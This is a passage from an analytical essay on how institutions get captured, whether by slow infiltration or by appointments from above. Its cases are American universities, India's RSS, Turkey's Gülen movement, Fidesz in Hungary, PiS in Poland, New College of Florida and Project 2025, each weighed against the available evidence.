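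Some of the rise could also have come from existing professors changing their minds. If 4% of posts change hands each year, and 1% of the remaining moderates and conservatives start calling themselves liberal, the share of new hires who must be liberal to explain the rise falls from 74% to about 63%. Professors who disliked the Iraq war or the Republican Party's growing hostility to universities might well have changed labels at that rate.

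If new recruits had been moving the faculty left for a long time, younger professors should be further left than older ones. Baum and colleagues found the reverse in voter records from 2017 to 2023. Tenured professors were 6 percentage points more likely than assistant professors to be Democrats. Younger people may avoid party labels, or departments may favour Democrats for tenure, so this gap doesn't rule out heavily liberal hiring in the 2000s, but it gives no sign that such hiring continued.

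The formula supports the older claim less well. If 4% to 5.5% of posts turned over each year, about 70% to 80% would have passed to someone new between 1969 and 1998. Since the liberal share ended where it began, recruits must have been about 45% liberal on average, unless professors already in post were moving right. Radicals certainly joined the faculty in those years, but so did enough moderates and conservatives to balance them.

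### Whether college changes students

Rufo's account of how politics spread from universities to other institutions depends on students adopting their professors' views and keeping them after they leave. Students do move left on average. Yoav Goldstein and Matan Kolerman examined about 300,000 students at 477 colleges and found that the share who called themselves liberal or far left rose by about seven points between entry and graduation. In a study described by the research news site PsyPost, about 58% of students who graduated between 1994 and 2019 didn't change their political identity. The average shift in that study was close to zero in the mid-1990s and grew later. Professors may not be the only cause of the shift, because young adults who never went to college may also have changed.

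To isolate the effect of instructors, Baum and colleagues followed 43,321 students who entered one selective flagship university between 2010 and 2018. They compared students who took the same course in different terms, some with a Democratic instructor and some without. Students rarely know or care about an instructor's party when they schedule a required course, so the difference is close to random. Taking about three more courses with Democrats made students an estimated 0.4 percentage points less likely to be Democrats after college, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than about half a point. Among 5,646 students who answered the university's survey more than once, the liberal share rose from 61% to 69%, but the rise was no larger in majors with more Democratic instructors.

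This is the best evidence against the idea that left-wing professors convert their students, but it comes from one university, and party registration may miss changes of opinion on particular issues. The design also can't detect the effect of anything that all instructors of a course have in common. If the standard syllabus leans left, students of Republican and Democratic instructors will all read it.

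Goldstein and Kolerman find that a student's field does affect political attitudes, through academic content and teaching rather than social life or expected earnings, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does studying economics and business make students more conservative?* (2025). They estimate that if everyone studied economics or business, the ideological gap between graduates and other Americans would shrink by about a third. Their results are compatible with those of Baum and colleagues if the subject matters and the instructor's party doesn't. Baum and colleagues do find that liberal classmates have a small effect, and suspect that friends and campus life matter more than lectures.

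### Planning and effect

Marcuse and others openly recommended a long march, so some American radicals had a strategy, but there is much less evidence that they coordinated it. Nobody has shown that they had anything like the Federalist Society's network. The Weathermen numbered a few hundred at most, while the country had roughly half a million college teachers in the 1970s, and educated radicals might have chosen teaching without being told to. Kimball's book doesn't provide evidence of coordination, because it consists largely of portraits of cultural figures. Sidorsky (2002) noted in a review that Kimball didn't look for a coherent set of root causes. Rufo's route into a university was better organised, since Florida's governor appointed him to the board of New College as part of a takeover from above.

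An unplanned change can still affect what universities do. In HERI's surveys, the share of professors who thought it important to encourage students to become "agents of social change" rose from 57.8% in 2007–08 to 80.6% in 2016–17. The phrase doesn't specify which change, but the rise suggests many professors now see their job differently. The evidence on course content is less clear. At the flagship university that Baum and colleagues studied, the average student took fewer than two courses whose descriptions mentioned topics such as diversity or gay rights. Democratic instructors didn't add such topics more often than others who taught the same course, but departments offered more of them as more liberal students enrolled. Student demand seems to have changed the curriculum more than professors' party affiliation did, although course descriptions don't show how a lecturer treats a topic.

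Professors' politics may affect their research more than their teaching. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined 71 research teams that used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams whose members favoured immigration tended to report more favourable effects of immigration. If nearly everyone in a field shares an outlook, the field could therefore repeat the same errors, with few colleagues inclined to look for them. The university would then be failing at its stated purpose, even if every appointment had been fair.

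The effect outside universities is the hardest to establish. Rufo cites a Treasury Department document on systemic racism as proof that the march had reached the federal government, but the libertarian magazine Reason replies that the document was probably thrown away immediately. The Bulwark found some company training courses as dogmatic as he described, including one at Walmart that treated objectivity as a trait of white culture. It also found that when he quoted a list of words that participants in a Sandia National Laboratories course associated with white men, he left out the positive and neutral ones. Companies that adopted the vocabulary kept the same owners and stayed in the same business, and by the summer of 2023 some were reportedly already cutting their diversity programmes.

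## 1925 to 2026: the RSS in India and the Gülen movement in Turkey

Large organisations in India and Turkey spent decades preparing people for public life, whereas nobody has shown that an organisation placed radicals in American universities. People disagree about how much control the Indian and Turkish organisations kept over those people afterwards. The Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), or National Volunteer Organisation, recruits openly, and one of its former full-time organisers, Narendra Modi, has been India's prime minister since 2014. The movement around the Turkish preacher Fethullah Gülen also ran its schools openly, but many of its followers in the police, courts and army hid their allegiance. The movement became powerful within about ten years of finding an ally in government, but that ally then destroyed it in Turkey.

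### Daily branches and full-time organisers

Keshav Baliram Hedgewar, a doctor in the central Indian city of Nagpur, started the RSS in 1925 by inviting young men from his neighbourhood to regular meetings at his family's house. He wanted Hindu society to be so well organised that no foreign power would dare threaten it. The RSS's basic unit is still the *shakha*, a local branch where men and boys meet every day to sing patriotic songs, play games, exercise and study Hindu nationalism. *The Organization That Remade India* (Drexel, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of how the branches spread along the railways and became a substitute family for young men who had moved to the cities.

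The branches also recruit talented people in small towns that universities and political parties tend to overlook. Organisers give promising members harder tasks, and some become *pracharaks*, full-time workers who vow not to marry or accumulate wealth. Modi, a tea seller's son from Gujarat, joined through a branch. The RSS sent him to its student wing and later lent him to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which now governs India.

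At the end of its centenary year, in October 2026, the RSS announced that it had 101,151 daily branches, according to Prokerala's *RSS daily shakhas cross 1.01 lakh mark during centenary year* (2026). These figures all come from the RSS, and they don't always agree. Its spokesman counted 110,849 locations, including those that meet only weekly or monthly, but a few days later the general secretary gave 103,397, according to Hindustan Times' *RSS to be expanded into 88 regional units* (2026). Formal training is more selective. *RSS Annual Meet in Belagavi* (2026) reports that 18,842 volunteers attended the year's 95 training camps, fewer than one volunteer for every five branches. Drexel puts total membership at about 5 million, or one Indian in 280.

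### Unions, schools and a party

The RSS's early leaders avoided politics. That changed after Nathuram Godse, a former member, murdered Mohandas Gandhi in January 1948. The government banned the RSS five days later and lifted the ban in July 1949, after the organisation adopted a written constitution and agreed to work openly. M. S. Golwalkar, then its leader, had learned how vulnerable the RSS was without political friends. He lent some of his best organisers to a new party, the Bharatiya Jana Sangh, the forerunner of the BJP.

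The student wing, the ABVP, also dates from 1948 and 1949. Kureshi (2025), in *Hindu Nationalism and Student Politics*, shows that the ABVP described itself as a peaceful, non-political body interested in service while organising protests and promoting Hindu nationalism. He worked mainly from the movement's own publications, because neither the ABVP nor the RSS would let him see their records. A trade union, a religious council and a network of schools followed, and each became the largest of its kind in India.

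Drexel thinks these counter-institutions explain the movement's success. In his view, the RSS built its own organisations, rather than competing for the existing universities and newspapers, until it had leaders ready to send into the established ones. Tariq Thachil's *Elite Parties, Poor Voters* (2014) found that schooling and health care from RSS affiliates also helped the BJP gain support among poor and lower-caste Indians, who had little reason to vote for a party of the upper castes. Winning votes through services is open persuasion, though it depended on the state providing poor services.

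### How many organisations belong to the network

The RSS acknowledges about three dozen affiliates, but Felix Pal, a political scientist at the University of Western Australia, has found many more. *Organizational Diffusion* (Pal, 2025) analyses 2,831 organisations and describes the strategy as "covert civil society expansion". The Caravan's *Seeing the Sangh* is a public map of more than 2,500 of them. Pal's team spent six years on the work, using mostly the movement's own publications and checking them against academic studies, financial filings and government documents.

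The researchers scored each organisation on 34 criteria, which cover material ties such as shared officers, addresses, events or money, but not ideology. A definite tie scores 1, a probable one 0.5 and a possible one 0.25, and the total can't exceed 1. Four possible ties therefore score the same as one definite tie. The map labels an organisation "thin evidence" if the team found only one piece of information connecting it to the network.

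The method is good at finding connections but less good at showing who gives orders. The Caravan's *New Investigation Lays Bare the Largest Far-Right Network in History* (2025) calls the organisations "tightly networked parts of one large entity". In The Federal's *Why Felix Pal thinks RSS is an 'aloof parent'*, Pal himself describes a looser network. He says most of the organisations are small, some with fewer than six workers, and many of the schools and clinics may have only one link to the rest. He also says conflict inside the network is rife. The trade union, for example, often opposes the BJP's economic reforms.

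Mohan Bhagwat, the head of the RSS, calls its affiliates independent and autonomous, and insists in a speech Pal quotes that the RSS "does not control, neither directly nor remotely". But the RSS lends them pracharaks as senior managers and regularly brings them and the BJP together to coordinate policy, so it has at least the means to influence them. The RSS also isn't registered as a legal entity, so it doesn't have to disclose its members or funding.

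The RSS is less open than its public drills suggest. Pal (2024), in *Similarity Heuristics in the Indian Far Right*, argues that the uniforms help disguise its size, because observers assume that anyone without one doesn't belong. A family that sends a child to an affiliated school may not know about the connection. An official who hides an allegiance from an employer is a different case, but neither the family nor the employer can judge an influence they don't know about.

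### Cultural service and the left's long march

The RSS describes its work as building character and serving society. In his annual address in October 2024, published as *Excerpts of the Speech by Param Pujaniya Sarasanghachalak Shri. Mohan Bhagwat*, Bhagwat asked families of different castes to celebrate festivals together, save water and teach children good values at home. Drexel adds that members drop caste titles at meetings and clean latrines, a job that upper-caste Hindus traditionally refused. Critics say the movement's idea of a Hindu nation makes Muslims and Christians, who together are about 17% of the population, second-class citizens. Some also accuse the RSS of taking a direct part in attacks on these minorities, which it denies.

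In the same speech, Bhagwat accused "Cultural Marxists" and others of planning to destroy India's traditions. He said they begin by bringing "mind-shaping systems and institutions" such as schools and the media under their influence. Later in the speech, he called for a new system of teacher orientation so that teachers would set an example of traditional values. *The Long March of Ideas* (2026), published in the movement's magazine, Organiser, uses Dutschke's metaphor and groups cultural Marxism with protest movements in Ukraine, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal. The uprisings in Ukraine, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka took months, so they are poor examples of a long march.

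The accusation has some basis in Indian history. From the 1960s, Congress party governments commissioned several Marxist historians to write national school textbooks, and in 1972 the education minister Nurul Hasan helped set up a historical research council under left-leaning scholars. But ministers made these appointments openly, so the scholars had no need to infiltrate the institutions.

### Appointments and textbooks since 2014

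The BJP won a parliamentary majority in 2014 and used the same powers. In 2015 the government made Gajendra Chauhan, an actor and BJP member whom Kureshi calls a functionary of the movement, chairman of the national film institute. Its students went on strike for 140 days. In March 2017 more than 700 academics and vice-chancellors from 51 universities attended a closed meeting in Delhi on bringing a "true nationalist narrative" to academia, according to The Caravan's *The Takeover* (2019). Bhagwat was one of the main speakers.

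A meeting like that is evidence of a plan and some coordination, but it doesn't show what the participants did afterwards. Janata Weekly's *A Brief History of India’s Education System, Part 4F* makes a stronger claim, describing a "vicious assault" on universities that had previously faced only limited political interference. Its account of the earlier period is too generous, given how Congress ministers had chosen historians. A count of vice-chancellors with RSS connections before and after 2014 would be more useful than a list of controversial names.

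The changes to textbooks are easier to establish, because anyone can compare the editions. In 2022 and 2023 the national curriculum council, NCERT, removed a chapter on the Mughal courts from a history book for the final years of school. It also cut passages on the 2002 riots in Gujarat, which happened when Modi led the state, and a reference to the ban on the RSS after Gandhi's murder. NCERT said it wanted to reduce pupils' workload after the pandemic. That could explain why it cut a whole chapter, but it hardly explains why it removed a sentence about the RSS.

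Such changes may not last. A BJP-led government introduced new history textbooks in 2002, and the Congress-led government that took office in 2004 replaced them. It is also unclear how much the latest edits have affected Indian pupils' beliefs, although researchers have measured the effects of textbooks elsewhere.

In July 2024 the Indian government lifted a 1966 ban on central civil servants taking part in RSS activities. Officials who attend a branch no longer have a reason to hide it, which should make RSS supporters in the civil service easier to count, if such a count is allowed.

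### The RSS and the BJP after the centenary

The BJP says it has 140 million members, 28 times as many as the RSS, and it depends less on its parent organization than it once did. During the 2024 election campaign, the party's president, J. P. Nadda, said it could now run its own affairs. The BJP then lost its majority and had to rely on coalition partners. Pal describes deep dissatisfaction in the RSS with the cult of personality around Modi, which conflicts with its ideal of the anonymous worker. Drexel notes that stories about the party's growing independence gave way to stories about how much it needs RSS volunteers at elections.

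The RSS is still expanding. It plans to replace its 46 provinces with 88 smaller units, and its general secretary reported in November 2026 that the number of branches in West Bengal had risen by 150%. Bhagwat's tour of New York, Toronto and London in August 2026 drew scrutiny the RSS was not used to, and nearly 270 organisations asked Canada to refuse him entry.

### Gülen's dormitories and exam centres

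Gülen was a state-employed preacher who moved to İzmir, on Turkey's west coast, in 1966. His followers began with summer camps, dormitories and shared flats, where older students supervised the younger ones' studies and prayers. In the 1980s they added private schools and centres that prepared pupils for national examinations. Pupils needed high marks to enter a good university, so the centres attracted ambitious families who had no particular interest in Gülen. Teachers could offer able children from poorer homes a free place and know them for years before suggesting a career.

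Some graduates went into business, teaching or the movement's newspapers, while others entered the police, the courts and the army. The army regularly expelled officers it suspected of religious activism, so followers there had a strong reason to hide their beliefs. The sociologist Joshua Hendrick, who studied the movement before its fall, calls its general approach "strategic ambiguity". People could take part without joining anything, and leaders could claim or disown an organisation as it suited them. The movement had no membership list, and estimates of Gülen's following in the 1990s ranged from 200,000 to 4 million.

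In 1999, soon after Gülen moved to the United States, Turkish television broadcast a recording in which he appeared to tell followers to move unnoticed through "the arteries of the system" until they reached the centres of power. He said someone had manipulated the recording. A Turkish court acquitted him in 2006 of trying to overthrow the secular state. He also argued that citizens can't infiltrate their own country's institutions, because they have a right to work there. That is a fair defence of taking a state job, but it doesn't justify officials secretly taking instructions from someone else.

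### The alliance and the trials of officers

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the November 2002 election with 34% of the vote, which gave it nearly two thirds of the seats. Its leaders came from a different Islamic tradition from Gülen's followers, but both groups feared the army and the senior judges, who had removed earlier religious politicians. The AKP now had authority over appointments but few trained officials it trusted. Gülen's movement, which had no party of its own, had plenty of graduates.

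From 2007 police and prosecutors, many of whom were later identified as Gülen's followers, investigated two alleged military conspiracies known as Ergenekon and Sledgehammer. Erdoğan supported the investigations and once called himself the prosecutor of the Ergenekon case. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 officers in the Sledgehammer case of planning a coup. The main evidence was computer files that supposedly dated from 2003. Pınar Doğan, whose father was the leading defendant, and her husband, the economist Dani Rodrik, showed that the files contained traces of software released in 2007 and names that some organisations had adopted only after 2003.

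The courts reversed themselves after the alliance broke down. In 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had been unfair, and in 2015 a new court acquitted all the remaining defendants. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court sentences 3 former judges in controversial coup trial* reports that three former appeals judges later received sentences of almost 13 months each for abuse of office in the case. The website belongs to exiled critics of the government, some of them close to the movement, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate these convictions.

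The trials removed senior army officers years before they would have retired, which let those below them rise faster. Some of the officers accused of leading the 2016 coup attempt had been promoted in this way. Most scholars now blame Gülen's followers for the false evidence used in the trials, though the movement denies responsibility. The AKP also gained, since the army could no longer threaten it.

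### The civil service exam of 2010

More than 800,000 people sat Turkey's civil service examination in July 2010. Of these, 350 answered all 120 education questions correctly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *32 arrested in exam cheating case*, and the authorities held that part again. Many Turks believe that Gülen's followers stole the questions to get their own people into the state.

The theft itself is well supported. Hürriyet Daily News' *Prosecutors confirm fraud in the 2010 public personnel test* quotes a letter that cites confessions and technical reports as evidence that someone had the questions at least 12 days early. At that point prosecutors had about 2,600 suspects and had indicted 230. Daily Sabah's *3 FETÖ members sentenced in cheating scandal* (2017) reports that in July 2017 a court sentenced three people to 14 years each for fraud, forgery and membership of a terrorist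 group. Daily Sabah supports the government, which calls the movement FETÖ.

Another court convicted Ali Demir, a former head of the state examination centre, of misconduct over leaks between 2010 and 2015, but acquitted him of belonging to the movement, according to Duvar English's *Former Turkish exam watchdog acquitted of Gülen network membership charge*. Duvar English's *Indictment suggests former ÖSYM leader hired Gülenists* quotes an informant who said that followers of Gülen had told him to set up a server for copying questions, but that he wasn't sure which exams they had stolen.

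The case against Gülen himself rests on prosecutors' claims, reported in Benli's *Gülen ‘first recipient’ of leaked Turkish civil servant exam questions*, that an internet address showed he had received the questions first and that he passed them on for distribution. Gülen denied running a secret organisation inside the state. He died in Pennsylvania in October 2024 without standing trial for the theft, so no court tested the evidence against him in his presence.

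Even on the prosecution's account, the Gülen movement could have captured very little of the state through this exam. The 2,600 suspects were about one in 300 of the candidates. If all of them had cheated and got jobs, they would have made up roughly 0.1% of Turkey's public employees. Stealing the questions for an entrance exam to a small, powerful profession, such as the judiciary, would have mattered much more.

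### The break, the coup attempt and the purge

In February 2012 prosecutors summoned Hakan Fidan, the head of intelligence and a close ally of Erdoğan, for questioning. Duvar English's *Turkish court sentences 10 to life in prison over 2012 summoning* describes this as the first power struggle between the movement and the AKP. In November 2013 the government announced it would close the private exam centres, which supplied the movement with money and recruits. A month later police detained the sons of three ministers in a corruption investigation.

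Erdoğan called the investigation a judicial coup and had thousands of police officers reassigned. The corruption may have been real even if the prosecutors had political motives. Reza Zarrab, a gold trader at the centre of the case, later told a court in New York that he had bribed a Turkish minister. Erdoğan also complained that his government had given the movement everything it asked for. If that was true, the AKP knew whom it was appointing, and the infiltration was hidden mainly from the public and the old secular elite.

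On 15 July 2016 a group of officers sent tanks into the streets and bombed parliament. About 250 people died resisting them, and the coup failed by morning. Gülen condemned it and denied any part in it. Duvar English says people generally believe Gülenist officers and senior civilian followers were the main actors, though some details remain unclear. The British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2017 that individual followers had been involved, but that public evidence didn't show that Gülen or the movement as a whole had directed the coup.

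The day after the coup attempt, the authorities suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total. They could hardly have investigated so many people overnight, so they must have had lists ready. At a normal turnover rate of 4%, it would take about five years to replace that many. Within eight days the government had closed 1,043 private schools, 1,229 charities and foundations, and 15 universities. By the widest counts, it eventually suspended or dismissed more than 160,000 public employees. Emergency decrees dismissed about 125,000 of them by name and without a hearing. The army estimated that 8,651 soldiers had taken part in the attempt. West Germany's radicals decree, by comparison, had led to about 260 dismissals.

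### Secrecy, speed and dependence

The BJP first led a stable national government in 1999, 74 years after the RSS was founded, and won a majority 15 years later. Gülen's followers helped put much of the army's leadership on trial about 40 years after the movement's first dormitories opened, and only ten years after the AKP came to power. Secrecy got them into institutions that would otherwise have rejected them. But their alliance with the AKP probably mattered more, because most of their visible gains came after 2002, when the people making appointments were their allies.

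Hidden supporters can't campaign openly for protection, and the Gülen movement had no party or voters of its own to turn to when the AKP became its enemy. The RSS has survived three bans, in 1948, in 1975 and after a Hindu crowd destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya in 1992. Each time, its members could go back to branches in their own neighbourhoods. The 1975 ban helped the RSS, because its members were imprisoned with other opponents of Indira Gandhi and this made it more respectable. But it has never faced a purge on the Turkish scale, so its resilience isn't fully comparable.

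The movement's secrecy also endangered people who had nothing to hide. Turkish officials had no membership list, so they treated ordinary choices as signs of loyalty to Gülen, such as holding an account at a particular bank, joining a legal union or using a messaging application called ByLock. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that 11,480 people had been wrongly listed as possible ByLock users, because other applications had redirected their phones to ByLock's server. By January 2023 a government commission had reviewed 127,292 appeals against dismissals and other emergency measures and accepted 17,960 of them, about 14%.

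In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rights of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher convicted of membership of a terrorist organisation mainly because he had used the ByLock app. The court ruled this way partly because Turkish judges had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt. About 8,500 similar complaints were pending before the court. A Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya the following year and convicted him again.

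## 2010 to 2026: capture from above by elected governments

The Gülen movement gained power through a friendly government and lost it when that government turned against it. An elected government that wants loyal institutions doesn't depend on an ally in this way. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's election of April 2010. That was more than the two thirds of seats needed to change the constitution, and a new one was in force by January 2012.

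Election winners are entitled to change policy, but stopping later winners from changing it back is a different matter. Hungary's parliament passed a flat income tax as an ordinary policy in 2010. At the end of 2011 it put the single rate into a "cardinal" law, which only a two-thirds majority can amend. A later government with 55% of the seats would have had to keep the single rate even if its voters had rejected it.

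### How Fidesz used its majority

The new rules lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 and forced out about 270 judges and prosecutors. They were a small part of the judiciary, but the oldest judges often run the courts, so many senior positions became vacant at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the change unlawful in November 2012. Judges could then return, but former court presidents got that post back only if it was still vacant. Many took compensation instead. In 2013 Fidesz lifted the age limit so that five of its preferred Constitutional Court judges could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

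András Baka, the chief justice, had criticised these reforms. The government removed him three years before his term ended by reorganising the Supreme Court under a new name. It also required the new chief justice to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, which excluded Baka because his 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. That court ruled in his favour in 2014 but could not reinstate him.

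Fidesz also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, so it could fill more than a quarter of the seats without waiting for anyone to leave. It lengthened the judges' terms from nine years to twelve, and gave the chief prosecutor and the members of the media regulator nine-year terms, long enough to outlast two elections. Péter Polt, a former Fidesz parliamentary candidate, was chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025 and then became president of the Constitutional Court.

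In November 2018 pro-government businessmen in Hungary donated more than 400 newspapers, websites and broadcasters to a single new foundation. The government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it a matter of national strategic importance. Fidesz politicians argued that the left had dominated the press before 2010. Private owners may support any party they like, but these outlets relied heavily on state advertising. Public television is a clearer case of capture because it had a legal duty of balance. During the 2022 election campaign it gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes of airtime.

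By 2023 Orbán's government had transferred 21 universities to foundations. It appointed the first board members, including several serving ministers, for indefinite terms and let them choose their own successors. Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a private college whose board Orbán's political director chaired, received 10% of the oil company MOL and 10% of the drug company Richter. The college trains talented students for public life, so Fidesz was also funding the slower kind of influence that the RSS gets from its branches.

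### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026. His centre-right party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that this nearly reversed the 2022 result. Tisza got 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, and Fidesz had got 68% with the same share.

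Fidesz had redesigned the electoral system to reward the winner, and that system gave Magyar the power to undo Fidesz's work. Changing the constitution takes 133 votes, and Tisza has 141. Under a proportional system, Tisza's 54% of the vote would have produced about 107 seats, enough to make Magyar prime minister but not to remove most of Orbán's appointees. Because a slightly smaller victory might have changed very little, the Hungarian reversal is weak evidence that capture from above is easy to undo.

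### What the new government has undone

The private media collapsed first. Political Wire's *Orban’s Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from June that Mediaworks, the main pro-Orbán publisher, was dismissing hundreds of journalists and closing several titles. Its daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, dismissed half its staff and planned to print only once a week, according to Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026). In Bábel's *Tanács Zoltán a fideszes médiabirodalom összeomlásáról* (2026), the Tisza politician Zoltán Tanács called the collapse an admission that the group had never been viable on the market. Tanács is not a neutral source, but the collapse followed Orbán's election defeat, which supports his claim.

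The government also suspended the news service of public television and radio and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's critics saw as a tool for intimidating them. ABC News' *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026) lists these measures alongside many dismissals of political appointees since May.

The university foundations will not close until 1 August 2027. Until then, the government is returning powers from their boards to the university senates, according to Palotás (2026), in *Lépésről lépésre írta le a kormány, hogyan fognak megszűnni a kekvák*. Open competitions will select replacements for board members who have served more than four years. Other foundations were due to close in summer 2026. Castles and shares worth hundreds of billions of forints were to go back to the state, according to Rovó, Tóth-Szenesi and colleagues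 (2026), in *Ez az a törvény, ami miatt magzatpózban sírhatnak a fideszesek*. Balázs Hankó of Fidesz objects that the European Commission never asked Hungary to abolish the foundations. He may be right, but the EU had barred these universities from new research and exchange grants since December 2022 because of who sat on their boards.

Two constitutional amendments went much further. The first, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which in effect bars Orbán from returning as prime minister, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). Parliament passed the second on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting. This amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, and removed Polt by setting a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges.

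Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July. He said he had no choice because it followed the letter of the law, but warned that it "inflicts a deep wound" on democracy and the separation of powers, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026). In August parliament elected Baka to succeed him. The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026) quotes Baka as saying that under Orbán "one party captured the state". He also told parliament that political change should not come through revenge.

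### Restoration or a second capture

Human Rights Watch accepts that the new government has a mandate to repair the damage, but compares the age limit with Fidesz's treatment of judges in 2011. The public had five days to comment on the July amendment. The government chose not to use Hungary's existing impeachment procedure for presidents. That is understandable, because the Constitutional Court under Polt would have decided the case, but every government that removes opponents from office can find a similar reason. Fidesz complains that the amendment cut short the terms of five constitutional judges and can permanently bar experienced members of parliament from standing again, according to *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* (Ancsy, 2026).

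Other parts of the July amendment make Magyar's work easier to reverse. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that the amendment reduced the number of subjects on which laws need a two-thirds majority and restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws. A government trying to entrench itself would be unlikely to do either. The new 12-year limit on serving in parliament is harder to defend, because it mainly hurts the party that has been there longest.

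In December the government published a bill to create a 40-member body to draft the next constitution, with seats for the opposition, universities and civil organisations. The political scientist Gábor Török sees restraint in this plan but notes that the body will have no decision-making power and that the government will write the final text (Gábor 2026, *Így készül az új alkotmány*). On 11 and 12 December the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, was due to discuss Sulyok's removal.

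Magyar's government removed the most visible office-holders in only about three months. Removing them doesn't replace the judges, prosecutors and officials who rose through the ranks during sixteen years of Fidesz rule. Some will probably serve the new government faithfully, and dismissing the rest for their opinions would repeat what Fidesz did.

### Poland without a constitutional majority

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023 without enough seats to amend the constitution. It used ordinary laws instead, and sometimes ignored the constitution. In 2015 its majority elected three Constitutional Tribunal judges to seats that the previous parliament had lawfully filled. Judges had elected 15 members of the council that nominates all Polish judges, until a 2017 law let parliament choose them. By the time PiS lost power, the new council had nominated well over 2,000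 judges for appointment or promotion, in a judiciary of about 10,000.

Donald Tusk's coalition won 248 of the 460 seats in October 2023, fewer than the 276 votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member votes. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, vetoed some of the coalition's laws and sent others to the Constitutional Tribunal, where PiS appointees could block them. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the presidency with 50.9% of the vote. His term lasts until 2030 and the next parliamentary election is due in 2027, so he could still hold the veto after the coalition leaves office.

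Tusk's government moved fastest on public television and radio, using company law to dismiss their managers in December 2023. When Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, the government put them into liquidation, which let it keep them running under its own managers. Critics of PiS disagreed about whether this was legal. According to Press' *Wspólna sprawa. Po klęsce Viktora Orbána odzyskiwanie mediów na Węgrzech idzie opornie*, recovering the media is going only slightly more smoothly in Budapest than in Warsaw.

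The judges are a harder problem because, although their appointments were flawed, they have since decided a vast number of ordinary cases, and many had done no more than apply for a job. In 2024 the Venice Commission advised Poland not to cancel all the appointments at once without looking at individual circumstances.

PiS captured less than Fidesz did, but its changes have been harder to reverse. Orbán had given a two-thirds majority so much power that any opponent who won one could use that power against him. In Poland, the presidency kept its independent powers, and PiS's allies still held it after the party lost the government.

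### New College of Florida

American governors can take over a public university without changing a constitution. In January 2023 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, appointed six new trustees to New College, a public liberal arts college with about 700 students and a left-wing reputation. One was Christopher Rufo, who believes that radicals spent decades capturing American universities. Within a month the board had replaced the president. It soon closed the diversity office, and in August it voted to end the gender studies programme. By then more than a third of the faculty had left, which would have taken about eight years at the 5.5% annual turnover typical of American faculties.

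The college recruited many athletes, and enrolment recovered. DeSantis and Rufo argue that voters who pay for a public college may decide what it is for. State law supports them on the appointments, since it lets the governor appoint six of the 13 trustees and a state board another five. Trustees serve five-year terms, so later governors can change the board the same way, but they will find it much harder to bring back the professors who left.

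### From Project 2025 to the civil service

The Heritage Foundation, one of the think tanks from the 1970s, planned something similar for the federal government. More than a hundred conservative groups joined its Project 2025, which is best known for a policy book of about 900 pages. The project also included a database of candidates for government jobs, a training course and a plan for the first 180 days. The organisers wanted a new president to have loyal staff ready on the first day. The project never had legal force, and Donald Trump disowned it during the 2024 campaign, but he then appointed several of its contributors. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on the president's office, became budget director.

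A US president normally fills about 4,000 political posts. Trump's order of 20 January 2025 revived Schedule F, a job category from his first term, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. Career officials in posts that influence policy would lose most of their protection against dismissal, including the right to appeal to an independent board. The government's personnel office estimated that this would affect about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal workforce. Its final rule, issued in February 2026, took effect on 9 March, but the president must issue a further order to move particular posts into the category. Unions have challenged the policy in court.

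A later president could legally cancel the policy, as Joe Biden did with the first version two days after taking office in 2021, before agencies had moved many people. But some experienced officials may have left by then.

### Federal pressure on universities

The federal government pays for much of the research at private universities such as Columbia and Harvard. In March 2025 the administration cancelled $400 million in grants to Columbia, accusing it of tolerating harassment of Jewish students. That July, Columbia agreed to pay more than $220 million and accept an outside monitor, and it got most of the grants back.

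In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded that Harvard commission an outside audit of the political views of its students and staff. It also demanded that departments lacking "viewpoint diversity" hire enough new professors to provide it. The government was asking for influence over the political makeup of the university's new hires. Harvard refused, and the administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the freeze violated the university's freedom of speech and the procedures Congress had set. The administration appealed.

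In October 2025 the Trump administration offered nine universities a "compact" that promised favourable treatment in return for changes to admissions, hiring and campus politics. Most declined. New College of Florida, which wasn't among the nine, said it would gladly sign. The administration has since similarly used federal purchasing to set political conditions for AI models.

### Who should control the officials

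The administration says it is restoring democratic control. The constitution gives executive power to the president, whom voters can remove, while career officials keep their jobs whoever wins. The administration argues that if those officials obstruct a policy they dislike, the election has less effect than it should.

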